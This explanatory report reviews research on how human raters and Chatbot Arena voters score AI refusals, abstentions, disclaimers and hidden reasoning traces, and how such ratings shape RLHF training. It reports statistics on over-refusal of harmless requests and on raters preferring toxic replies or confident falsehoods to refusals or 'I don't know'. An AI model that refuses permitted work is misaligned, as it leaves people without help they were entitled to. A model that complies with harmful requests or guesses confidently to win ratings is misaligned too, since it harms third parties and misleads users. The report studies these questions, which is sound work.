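# How human raters score AI refusals, abstentions and withheld reasoning

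## What raters are asked to judge when a model holds something back

Companies that build AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, rely on people to judge the models' replies. Some of these raters are paid annotators, some take part in academic experiments, and many are ordinary users who vote for the better of two replies on a public website. Their judgements are used to rank models and to help train new ones. The model often holds something back by declining the request, stating that it does not know, or giving an answer without its reasoning. Raters tend to mark such replies down, and it is not obvious how often the replies deserve it.

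Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Here are five replies the person might get.

| Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Full answer | "Check with a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken several common blood pressure drugs." |
| Disclaimer | "I'm not a doctor and can't give medical advice. In general, though, ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it." |
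| Abstention | "I don't know whether those two are safe together." |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't advise on combining medicines." |
| Answer with withheld reasoning | The same words as the full answer, after ten seconds in which the screen displays only "Thinking". |

### What each kind of response holds back

A refusal declines the request on grounds of safety, ethics or policy. A reply with a disclaimer also states a limit or concern, but then attempts the task. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the reply addresses the user's task, so a reply that declines a question about illegal substances but offers to discuss legal alternatives is still a refusal. Pasch put technical refusals in a separate category, in which the model states that it lacks an ability or access to data, such as the live price of gold. Pasch counted replies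 that gave both ethical and technical reasons as ethical refusals.

In an abstention, the model gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge or confidence to give one, but researchers use the word inconsistently. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals over possible harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a broad definition and sorts the causes into the query itself, the model's knowledge and human values. *Twin Worlds* (2026) applies the word to questions that exceed what the model knows or what the evidence supports. Some researchers instead call abstentions refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" a refusal, although the only reasons they attached to it were missing or conflicting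 information.

The narrow sense of abstention works better for studying raters, because "I don't know" and "I won't tell you" give people different reasons to be annoyed. The two still overlap a little in the data, because some of Pasch's technical refusals cite a lack of information and are effectively abstentions.

A hedged answer is an answer that expresses doubt, such as "I think ibuprofen can interfere with some of those tablets, but I'm not certain." OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, separates hedging from abstention by whether the model has a leading guess. Suitable wording is "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" if it has none, and "I think" or "It might be" if it has a guess that may well be wrong. Hedges and disclaimers overlap, but a hedge expresses doubt about whether the answer is true, which a disclaimer may not. The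 ibuprofen disclaimer in the table, for example, is about whether the model is qualified to give medical advice.

Many current models produce a long step-by-step text, the reasoning trace, before the final answer. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of the trace, on the grounds that it may contain material that breaks the rules for final answers and that competitors could profit from it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that Google and Anthropic also display what seem to be summaries. They add that a trace may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, so a rater who never sees it may be missing less than it appears.

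Some studies let raters know that a reasoning trace exists, and others don't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, showed one group of participants a spinner with the text "AI is thinking" in place of the reasoning, so that everyone understood the system could reason. Palod and colleagues gave their comparison group only the question and the answer. Lower trust in the spinner group could partly reflect irritation at the concealment, which is much less likely in Palod and colleagues' group because they had no sign that anything was missing.

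### Votes, rating scales and behaviour

Researchers measure reactions to these responses in three ways, and each can miss things that the others pick up.

Most of the votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that collects preferences between pairs of replies. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the site to researchers, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting procedure. A visitor types a prompt and sees replies from two models side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes for the first reply, the second, a tie, or a fourth option that marks both replies as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it.

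Researchers use these votes to compute a win rate, the share of comparisons that a kind of response wins. Ties count separately, so the average win rate is below 50%. If 30% of comparisons end in a tie, one side wins in the other 70%, and the average response wins 35% of the time. The refusal penalty is the gap, if any, between the win rate of refusals and this average, rather than 50%.

Arena voters bring their own questions and presumably want the answers, which is a strength of the method. But a vote only compares two replies, and it records no reason. A refusal can win because the other reply is worse, and a loss is recorded the same way whether the voter found the refusal slightly less useful or outrageous. The voter is also the person whose request the model refused, so votes are a good measure of disappointment but a poor measure of whether the refusal was right. Kireyev (2026), in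 *RAW*, also notes that Pasch's comparison of win rates makes no causal adjustment. Prompts that draw refusals may differ from other prompts in ways that affect the vote.

Rating scales let researchers ask about one quality at a time. After each reply, Nahar and colleagues asked participants "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" on a scale from 1 ("Not at all satisfied") to 5 ("Completely satisfied"). Participants also rated how accurate the answer seemed on a separate five-point scale, and used a slider to estimate how confident the AI was, from 0 to 100%. Participants could therefore record both that an answer pleased them and that they doubted it, which they could not do with a single vote.

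The wording of a scale can partly determine the result. A participant who reads "I'm unable to answer that question" and is then asked how satisfied they are with "the AI's answer" has no answer to rate. Nahar and colleagues reasonably left out the accuracy question for abstentions, since there was no claim to check. As a result, abstentions and wrong answers can be compared on satisfaction but not on accuracy. The researchers also took the questions from a published test set rather than from the participants, so a participant who got no answer lost nothing.

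Behavioural measures record what people do. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants played hiring managers. They decided whether to hire a candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, then decided again, earning $0.075 for each correct decision. The researchers measured trust by how often the final decision agreed with the recommendation. Agreement with money at stake is harder to fake than a rating on a trust scale, but some of it is coincidental, because a participant who had already reached the same conclusion also counts as agreeing. The difference in agreement between groups that saw reasoning and groups that did not is therefore more informative.

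Kireyev's measure uses logs of real conversations, rather than questions, to record whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. This comes closest to what a company running a chatbot cares about, and the users aren't trying to please a researcher. Its weakness is that users can stay or leave for opposite reasons. A user who rewords a refused request and resends it counts as having stayed, just like one who is enjoying the conversation, and a user who leaves after a full answer may have got what they came for.

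### How ratings become a training signal

A low rating would matter little if it stayed in the study. Ratings of the same kind, however, go into training, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the standard pipeline in three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a numerical score $r$. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

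$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If raters picked full answers over refusals nine times in ten, the reward model would learn to score full answers about 2.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of 9), whatever the raters' reasons.

In the third stage, the language model writes replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developers use a training algorithm to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Whatever raters disliked becomes rarer, including things nobody set out to remove. If raters prefer helpful answers to refusals on harmless questions, training makes those refusals rarer, as intended. But if they also prefer answers to refusals on dangerous questions, training pushes the model towards compliance, and if they prefer a confident falsehood to "I don't know", it pushes the model towards guessing. Developers can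 add other training to counteract this, but first they have to know that raters have these preferences.

### When a low score is a bias

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that ratings always reflect preferences. People give answers on matters where they have no settled view, and they read the same instruction differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who takes it to mean actionable will mark down nearly every refusal, and the low score then reflects the instruction more than the refusal. So a low average cannot establish a bias against withholding. Establishing one requires a standard that is independent of how much the raters liked the response, and a case in which the score falls below that standard.

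Many low scores are fair, because refusing a harmless request is unhelpful. OpenAI's own specification labels some refusals "Overrefusal" violations. In one example, similar to the ibuprofen question, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of a reply that admits the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medication. It rejects both a bare "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. A rater who gives the bare abstention a low score is following the specification, but giving the guess a high score would contradict it.

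OpenAI ranks responses for accuracy, with a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Raters are biased by this standard if they score an answer they recognise as false above an abstention. Raters who believe a false answer and prefer it to "I don't know" have made a factual mistake instead, which needs a different remedy. To distinguish the two, a test has to ask raters both how accurate and how satisfying they find each response.

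Answers that raters merely doubt are harder to classify. Say that a right answer is worth 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth more than silence when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

In a pub quiz, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so answering is better than abstaining when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. For a drug interaction where a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold is 90%. A rater who prefers a shaky answer to an abstention may therefore be reasonable about trivia but reckless about medicine, and researchers cannot tell which unless they give some indication of the stakes.

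Under the standard of harm, a reply that complies with a harmful request should not beat one that declines it. Voters are badly placed to enforce this, because they got what they asked for and any injury may fall on somebody else. Someone other than the voter has to decide which requests are harmful. Pasch used an automated moderation tool from OpenAI, which makes the test possible at scale but makes its results subject to the tool's mistakes. The standard also does not mean that every refusal of a dangerous request should win. OpenAI also allows for "safe completion", and a reply that helps with the harmless part of a request may deserve to beat a flat refusal.

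Calibration is the standard for withheld reasoning. Trust should follow whether the answer is correct, and the display of reasons should raise it only where the reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call it appropriate trust when people trust correct answers and distrust incorrect ones. They define false trust as the share of the answers a person judges correct that are in fact incorrect:

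$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{answers judged correct but actually incorrect}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight problems, four with a correct AI answer and four with an incorrect one. A participant who accepted all eight answers would have a false trust rate of 50%. One who accepted only two answers, both correct, would have a rate of 0%, the best possible score, despite rejecting the other two correct answers. The researchers therefore also report how many of the correct answers participants accepted and how often participants' judgements were right overall.

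To test whether raters are right to trust an answer less when its trace is hidden, researchers can show the same answers to a second group with the trace visible and compare which answers each group accepts. If the second group accepts more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones, the trace helped raters tell them apart, and the lower trust in the bare answer was fair. If acceptance rises by the same amount for correct and incorrect answers, the trace persuaded raters without helping them judge correctness, and the bare answer's lower score is a bias.

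## Refusals in head-to-head votes

### Finding the refusals

Pasch took a public release of 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons and kept only the 49,938 in which the visitor typed a single prompt, read the two replies and voted. In a longer conversation, the visitor may reword a refused request or try to trick the model into complying, so the vote no longer reflects the first reply alone.

To find the refusals, Pasch searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The search turned up roughly 6,700 comparisons. Pasch labelled both replies in 1,750 of them by hand, using five types: ordinary answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals, ethical disclaimers and technical disclaimers. Pasch then used the labels to train a classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa-Large, and ran it on all 99,876 replies. It correctly classified 88% of the labelled replies held back for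 testing.

These labels are one person's judgement. As a check, Pasch had GPT-4-turbo label the same replies, and the two agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Pasch also reviewed 50 of the disagreements and sided with the human label in 49, but this review was not independent. The 88% figure comes from replies that Pasch selected for suspicious phrases, so the classifier may do better or worse on the full set. If it mislabels some ordinary answers as refusals, the true penalty is larger than the measured one, because those answers still win at the ordinary rate and raise the measured win rate for refusals.

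By this count, 2.7% of replies are ethical refusals and 3.2% are technical ones. Pasch's dataset is large enough that these small shares still amount to 2,655 ethical and 3,202 technical refusals. Refusals are even rarer in ordinary chat logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts them at around 2.5% of responses in the LMSYS collection and under 1% in WildChat.

### How often refusals win

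| Kind of response | Win | Loss | Tie | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The average reply in this dataset wins about 34% of its comparisons. The win rate is about 26 percentage points lower for ethical refusals and about 18 points lower for technical refusals.

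A prompt that makes one model refuse often makes the other refuse too, and a refusal can beat another refusal, so the last column counts only comparisons against ordinary answers. Ethical refusals won only 4% of these. Ethical disclaimers won 27%, nearly seven times the rate for ethical refusals, so voters object far less to a stated concern than to getting no help. Across all comparisons, ethical disclaimers won 38%, slightly more than the 36% for ordinary answers, but Pasch suspects that some of those wins came against outright refusals.

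### What the ties do to the penalty

A tie adds nothing to a win rate, so in that measure it counts the same as a loss. This is hard on refusals, which tie more often than any other kind of response. The alternative, familiar from chess, is to count a tie as half a win:

$$\text{score} = \text{win} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tie}$$

If each tie counts as half a win, an ordinary answer scores 36 + 15.5 = 51.5 and an ethical refusal scores 8 + 20.5 = 28.5, which narrows the gap between them from 28 points to 23. A technical refusal scores 16 + 19.5 = 35.5, which narrows its gap from 20 points to 16. Dropping the ties widens the gap for ethical refusals to 39 points, because they win 8 of every 59 decided comparisons, or 14%, while ordinary answers win 52%. The same votes can support a penalty of 23, 28 or 39 points for ethical refusals, so anyone quoting a single figure should also give the method.

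Counting a tie as half a point is fair only if the voter found the two replies equally good. Pasch's data has no separate category for votes that marked both replies as bad. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, counted these votes separately from ties in a later release. Among English-language votes from June to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 18.8% marked both replies as bad. Pasch's overall tie rate of 31% is high enough to suggest that it includes both. A voter who wanted an answer and got two refusals has good reason to choose "both bad", and half a point is then too generous. If none of the ties deserved credit, an ethical refusal's score would fall back to 8.

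### Separating the refusal from everything else

Raw win rates mix the effect of refusing with other differences. Refusals tend to be short, some models refuse more than others, and refusals often face other refusals. Pasch used a linear regression to hold these things constant. In simplified form, the equation for wins is

$$\text{win} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{type}} + \gamma_{\text{opponent type}} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

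Here "win" is 1 if the reply won and 0 if it did not. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in win rate when a reply is of a given type rather than an ordinary answer, with the type of the opposing reply held fixed. The controls are the two models, the length of each reply and how closely each matches the prompt. Pasch ran the same regression for losses and for ties, with these results in percentage points:

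| Kind of response | Change in wins | Change in losses | Change in ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclaimer | −7.3 | +11.3 | −4.0 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9.8 | +10.6 | −0.8 |
| Technical refusal | −21.4 | +16.2 | +5.2 |
| Ethical refusal | −37.5 | +32.0 | +5.5 |

The changes in each row must add up to zero, because every comparison ends in a win, a loss or a tie. In Pasch's main results table, the row for ethical refusals doesn't add up to zero. The change in ties is listed as 0.5 points, which leaves 5 points unaccounted for. The appendix has 5.5, the figure used here, which balances the row. The error looks like a misprint and does not affect the penalty itself.

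The regression also passes a check that Pasch does not mention. Each win for one side is a loss for the other, so a refusal should reduce its own side's wins by about as much as it reduces the other side's losses. Wins fell by 37.5 points when a side's own reply was an ethical refusal, and losses fell by 37.0 points when the opposing reply was one.

The 37.5-point penalty still shouldn't be read literally, because an ordinary answer wins 36% of the time and subtracting 37.5 points would give a negative win rate. A linear regression applies the same penalty everywhere, including to replies that had little chance of winning anyway. The coefficients are good evidence that refusals do much worse than disclaimers, and that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones. The 4% win rate is the safer guide to the size of the penalty in a typical contest with a full answer.

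### Why ethical refusals do worse than technical ones

Pasch set out two opposing predictions. Ethical refusals might do worse than technical ones because people treat a chatbot as a conversational partner and may feel judged when it calls their request inappropriate, but not when it says "I cannot access real-time data". Or they might do better because declining on principle looks responsible, while declining for lack of ability looks incompetent. The votes supported the first prediction. In Pasch's regression, ethical refusals lowered the win rate by 16 percentage points more than technical refusals did (p < 0.001).

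The gap is real, but the votes do not show that resentment caused it. Ethical refusals might lose more often simply because the competing answers are better. If a visitor asks for the current price of gold and neither model can look it up, one might say so while the other gives a figure that may be out of date or invented. Some voters will notice and prefer the admission. When a model declines to write a rude joke, the other model may well write exactly the joke the visitor wanted. The regression controls for whether the opponent answered, but not for how good its answer was.

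Whether the penalty is fair depends partly on why voters mark down a refusal. If they do so because they feel judged, they are reacting to its manner. If the other reply simply completed the task, they are comparing usefulness, which is what the site asks them to do. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to show people ethical and technical refusals of the same request against the same competing answer.

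### Longer and more relevant refusals

Some refusals did better than others. Pasch looked at their length in characters and used a language model to score how similar each one was in meaning to the prompt. A stock "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" scores low on similarity because it would fit any request.

Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation more similar to the prompt had a win rate 1.6 percentage points higher, and technical refusals 2.5 points higher. These gains are small compared with how far refusals trail other replies. Length seemed to matter more for ethical refusals, where one standard deviation of extra length went with a win rate 9 points higher, but it made no clear difference for technical ones.

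Pasch concludes that voters appreciate explanations and alternatives, but the length result gives this less support than it appears to. One standard deviation of extra length added 7.9 points across all types of response, so long refusals may do better only because voters prefer long replies in general. The estimate for refusals is also imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from about 3 to 15 points. Pasch probably measured the standard deviation over all replies, which would make it a very large increase for a refusal. In the 2024 votes that Caoui studied, one standard deviation was about 900 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to make a one-line refusal as long as an essay. Longer refusals may also differ from shorter ones in other ways that affect votes, such as which prompts they answer. An experiment that rewords the same refusal is a better test of phrasing.

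### When the prompt was sensitive

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the 2,655 prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal. The tool flagged 796 (30%) as potentially harmful. Pasch describes many of the rest as low-stakes requests, such as light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in video games.

Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, lost 43% and tied 45%. For unflagged prompts, the figures were 7%, 55% and 38%. Counting each tie as half a win, refusals scored 33.5% on flagged prompts and 26% on unflagged ones. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, and Pasch interprets it as a sign that users accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly harmful.

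At least part of this may be because two models are more likely to refuse the same prompt when it is plainly harmful, and a refusal is less likely to lose to another refusal than to an answer. The higher tie rate for flagged prompts is consistent with this explanation. Pasch does not adjust these figures for what the other model did, so they do not show how much voters' attitudes changed.

Pasch also breaks the flagged prompts down by category. Refusals had the highest win rates on hate speech (17%) and illicit activity (15%), but part of this breakdown is probably wrong. The "illicit" and "illicit violent" categories have identical win, loss and tie rates, although one contains 443 prompts and the other 199. "Sexual" and "violence" also share all three rates, with 42 and 234 prompts. Two such matches suggest that somebody copied the wrong rows. Pasch's remark that refusals do especially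 badly on both sexual and violent content may therefore rest on figures for only one of them. The hate speech figure doesn't have this problem, but it represents only about seven wins in 41 prompts.

Much of the penalty for refusing looks fair, given the prompts that the moderation tool did not flag. If one model refuses to tell a harmless joke and another tells it, voters are right to prefer the second reply. But the tool misses subtler harms, so some refusals of unflagged prompts were probably justified.

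The results for flagged prompts are more troubling, because refusals still lost almost four times as often as they won. This does not prove that voters preferred harmful replies, since the winning reply may have safely answered only the harmless part of the request.

*EvalTree* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It groups prompts by the skill they require and ranks models within each group. One group of Arena prompts, nominally about ethical and inclusive communication, contained many toxic requests. In that group, two small open models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 because voters tended to prefer toxic replies over refusals.

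Preferring the toxic reply is a bias if replies are judged by harm, but toxic language is not always dangerous. An insulting limerick may hurt nobody, while polite instructions for making a weapon might not be classed as toxic. The finding is most convincing as a warning about rankings, since a model can rank higher by agreeing to requests that its developers wanted it to decline.

### Whose prompts and whose votes

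Both models in an Arena vote answer the same prompt, so a refusal cannot lose merely because its prompt was harder than its opponent's. The site also picks the models, and according to *Chatbot Arena* it concentrates on pairs of similar strength, so refusals are not losing mainly to far better models.

But the prompts that draw refusals are not a random sample, and the people who send them may not be typical either. The 4% win rate measures how these visitors react when another model gives them what they asked for, not how a random member of the public would judge the same two replies. A few enthusiasts could also have cast a large share of these votes, and Pasch does not adjust for repeat voters. By January 2024 the site had received around 240,000 votes from just over 90,000 users, an average of between two and three each, but people who enjoy testing limits may have voted far more often.

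Arena visitors as a whole are also unusual. Caoui describes them as researchers, engineers and early adopters, and finds that coding and mathematics make up 21% of their English-language conversations, compared with 12% among ChatGPT users in 2024 and 5.1% in 2025. People who know how these systems work may be less patient with a refusal they consider unnecessary, or more forgiving of a technical one.

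The models in Pasch's data date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed when and how their models refuse. Newer models may give more partial answers and fewer flat refusals, which could reduce the number of penalised replies even if voters react to flat refusals as they did before.

### Other analyses and newer votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found the same dislike of refusals in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. Their method converts the difference between two replies into numbers, learns a small set of recurring differences, and has a language model describe each one. They then estimate how much each difference changes the win rate when length is held constant. In the Arena votes, the largest effect they report is for "refuses user's request", which lowers the win rate by 31 points. They did not start from a theory about refusals, so it is hard to argue that this result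 comes from a convenient definition of refusal.

Movva and colleagues' figure isn't directly comparable with Pasch's, because it doesn't separate ethical from technical refusals and it measures the contrast between a reply that refuses more and one that refuses less. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, which probably helps explain why the two replies differ in refusal in 16% of their data. They caution that their results are correlations.

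Movva and colleagues found the opposite preference in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of annotators' choices. There, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. Whether raters penalize refusals therefore depends on who is rating and what they are rating, and Arena visitors are judging replies to their own requests. Developers who train a model on both datasets are training it on contradictory preferences. When the researchers relabelled the Arena examples in which the preference against refusing was harmful, safety on a standard test of reward models improved by 37%, without reducing overall performance.

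*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a more recent public release of about 136,000 votes on 53 models, collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Caoui combined votes from that period with the 2024 votes, 241,768 comparisons in total, and found that users strongly dislike tentative replies. Tentative replies include disclaimers and statements such as "I don't know", but also ordinary hedging, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals. Caoui also found that the share of English-language votes marking both replies as bad fell from 18.8% in 2024 to 11.4% in 2025. Fewer cases in which both models refused could have contributed to this, but so could better answers. Pasch has published the refusal classifier, and running it on the 2025 votes would show whether the penalty for refusing has changed.

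### What refusals do to competition between providers

If users dislike refusals this much, a company with a strict model risks losing them to a company with a lax one. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) study this possibility in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, using data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They estimate a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics for inferring what people value from the options they pick. In the model, each option has a value to the user that is partly random, and the user chooses the option with the highest value.

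Caoui's model of Arena votes is of the same family and shows the mechanics. In its simplest form, with ties left out, the probability that reply A wins is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{1 + e^{v_A} + e^{v_B}}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the average values of the two replies and the 1 stands for the option of marking both as bad. Give an answer a value of 1 and a refusal a value of −2, numbers chosen only for illustration. The answer then wins 71% of the time and the refusal 4%, and the voter rejects both in the remaining 26%. If both models refuse, each wins 11% of the time and the voter rejects both in 79% of cases. The researcher works in the other direction, starting with the votes and finding the values that best explain them.

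Kireyev and Vitorino include the user's choice of prompt, which Pasch takes as given. In their model, users decide whether to send a safe prompt or a risky one, and then which AI's response is best, given that an AI may refuse. This partly answers the objection that refused prompts are not a random sample, because they also estimate the decision to send such a prompt.

They find that proprietary models give better responses and hold larger market shares than open-source models, but also refuse more often. This may be one reason Pasch's regression produced a larger penalty for refusals than the raw win rates did. If the models that refuse most are also the strongest, then by refusing they lose comparisons they would have been more likely than average to win.

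A made-up example shows how refusals can affect competition. Suppose a strong proprietary model's answers are worth 10 to a user, a weaker open model's answers are worth 7, and a refusal is worth nothing. Neither model refuses safe prompts, so the strong model wins those. On risky prompts, the strong model refuses 40% of the time and the open model 10%, so their expected values are 6 and 6.3. The open model wins that part of the market despite its worse answers. Now suppose a regulator makes both models refuse 40% of risky prompts. The open model's value drops to 4.2, below the strong model's 6, and the strong model takes both parts of the market. The same happens if the regulator makes both refuse only 10%, with values of 9 for the strong model and 6.3 for the open one.

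Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that, in the real market, strict moderation by proprietary providers lowers concentration because it leaves risky prompts to weaker open-source competitors. Applying the same moderation rules to all models could raise concentration in favour of the proprietary providers. A regulator that wants both safety and competition may therefore have to trade one against the other. Kireyev and Vitorino use their model to map the policies that offer the best available combinations of the two.

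Votes predict market shares imperfectly. As Caoui points out, Arena visitors pay nothing and can switch models freely. They also do not choose which models answer them. Someone with a subscription and months of saved conversations may put up with an occasional refusal that would have lost the model a vote on the Arena. If so, the lax models would gain fewer customers than the votes suggest.

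## How the wording of a refusal changes its ratings

Controlled experiments, unlike Arena votes, let researchers change the wording of a refusal while keeping the request the same. An early example, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of denial: a brief denial with no reason, which served as the baseline, and factual, diverting and opinionated denials. One study covered denials due to the model's technical limits, and a second covered denials on policy grounds.

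Wester and colleagues compared several styles of denial. Participants found the baseline denials significantly more frustrating, and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant, than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style. A bare "I can't help with that" withholds the same answer as a refusal that gives a reason, so raters must be reacting to more than the missing answer. The study didn't compare denials with actual answers, so it doesn't show how a well-worded refusal would rate against one.

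### Five replies to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, included full answers and gave participants a motive for asking. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each rated eight replies, giving 3,840 evaluations.

Zheng and colleagues chose 20 innocent-sounding questions, five in each of four areas: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They gave each question a benign motive and a malicious one. A participant asking "How do vaccines work?" might play a medical student working on an assignment, or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are ineffective. They kept a pair of motives only if at least five of six annotators agreed on which was which.

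GPT-4o then wrote five replies to each question, one for each strategy:

- **Direct refusal** declines in a few words and gives no reason.
- **Explanation** declines and gives the reason.
- **Redirection** declines but offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information without usable details, and does not mention that anything is missing.
- **Full compliance** answers the question completely.

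GPT-4o saw only the question, so the motive had no influence on what the replies contained.

Each participant used four chatbots, one per area, and gave each chatbot one benign and one malicious request. In the "aligned" group, the chatbots answered the benign requests in full and used one of the other four strategies on the malicious ones. In the "misaligned" group, they did the reverse. Everyone therefore saw four full answers and each of the other strategies once. After every reply, participants rated it on ten qualities, using seven-point scales.

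Zheng and colleagues report the results as differences from full compliance, which convert to these average ratings:

| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
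| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raises satisfaction by 0.77 points, about a fifth of the gap between a direct refusal and a full answer. It improves transparency ratings much more, closing over half of that gap. Redirection satisfies people about as much as explanation does, though Wester and colleagues' participants rated the diverting style more favorably. Zheng and colleagues' participants saw a full answer from the same chatbot alongside each refusal, which may have made redirection look worse by comparison.

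Raters score partial compliance far better than any of the open refusals. Zheng and colleagues say that it reduces negative perceptions by over 50% compared with direct refusal, which is correct if both are measured relative to full compliance. Direct refusal raises frustration 2.85 points above the level for a full answer, while partial compliance raises it 1.11 points, which is 61% less. The frustration score itself is only about a third lower, at 3.41 for partial compliance and 5.15 for direct refusal.

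Wording is only part of the reason. Partial compliance also gives people some of the information they asked for, and they can reasonably rate it higher for that. These replies are also likely to be longer than a one-line refusal, and length helped in the Arena votes.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Zheng and colleagues conclude that alignment with expectations affects perceptions far more than the user's motive does. They use "alignment" for both the experimental condition described above and a survey question about how well the reply matched expectations of "how much and what information should be shared". The large effects come from the survey question.

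They measure effects with $\eta^2$, which runs from 0 to 1. For satisfaction, the survey question has an $\eta^2$ of 0.733 and motive has 0.000. For helpfulness the values are 0.679 and 0.023. Zheng and colleagues describe these as proportions of variance explained, but the values for satisfaction add up to 1.28 across all the predictors, which is impossible for shares of one total. They do fit the formula for partial $\eta^2$:

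$$\text{partial } \eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance explained by the predictor}}{\text{variance explained by the predictor} + \text{unexplained variance}}$$

The regression leaves 21.8% of the variance in satisfaction unexplained, so a partial $\eta^2$ of 0.733 corresponds to about 60% of the total variance, which is still very large. But the same person answered both questions about the same reply, moments apart. Someone annoyed by a refusal will probably say both that it was unsatisfying and that it didn't match expectations, so the correlation is weak evidence that meeting expectations causes satisfaction.

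The experimental condition had a much smaller effect. Being in the misaligned group lowered ratings of ethical appropriateness by 0.38 points ($\eta^2$ = 0.013). For the same rating, $\eta^2$ was 0.219 for response strategy and 0.0004 for motive. Because the researchers assigned the strategies, this is better evidence that raters care more about what the chatbot does than about the motive they were given.

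### Ratings under a malicious motive

Zheng and colleagues also write that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign motives, but their satisfaction data suggest the opposite.

The claim rests on a regression with terms for strategy, motive, each combination of the two, and alignment. But anyone who knows the strategy and the motive also knows whether the reply was aligned, so the alignment term adds no information. The regression has eleven coefficients for only ten combinations of strategy and motive, and many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. It is therefore a mistake to interpret any of the combination terms alone, as Zheng and colleagues do. The predicted rating for each combination is the same whichever set the software picks. Adding up the coefficients gives these approximate satisfaction ratings, if the two groups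 were of equal size:

| Strategy | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Participants were slightly more forgiving of an open refusal when they had a malicious motive, which is consistent with Pasch's result for prompts that a moderation tool had flagged. They still much preferred a full answer, and even considered it more ethical. By the same calculation, full compliance with a malicious request scores about 5.8 for ethical appropriateness, and a refusal with an explanation scores about 4.8.

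Zheng and colleagues call this result concerning, but it doesn't show that raters are biased against justified refusals. The researchers had screened every reply for harmful content. With full compliance, the person planning the anti-vaccine speech received an accurate account of how vaccines work. Other malicious users asked about the benefits of a balanced diet or for examples of comedic satire. A participant could sensibly think that a chatbot should answer such questions, particularly when it has no way to detect the motive. To show the bias, researchers would need requests for which the full answer is itself dangerous, and showing such answers to hundreds of people raises obvious ethical problems.

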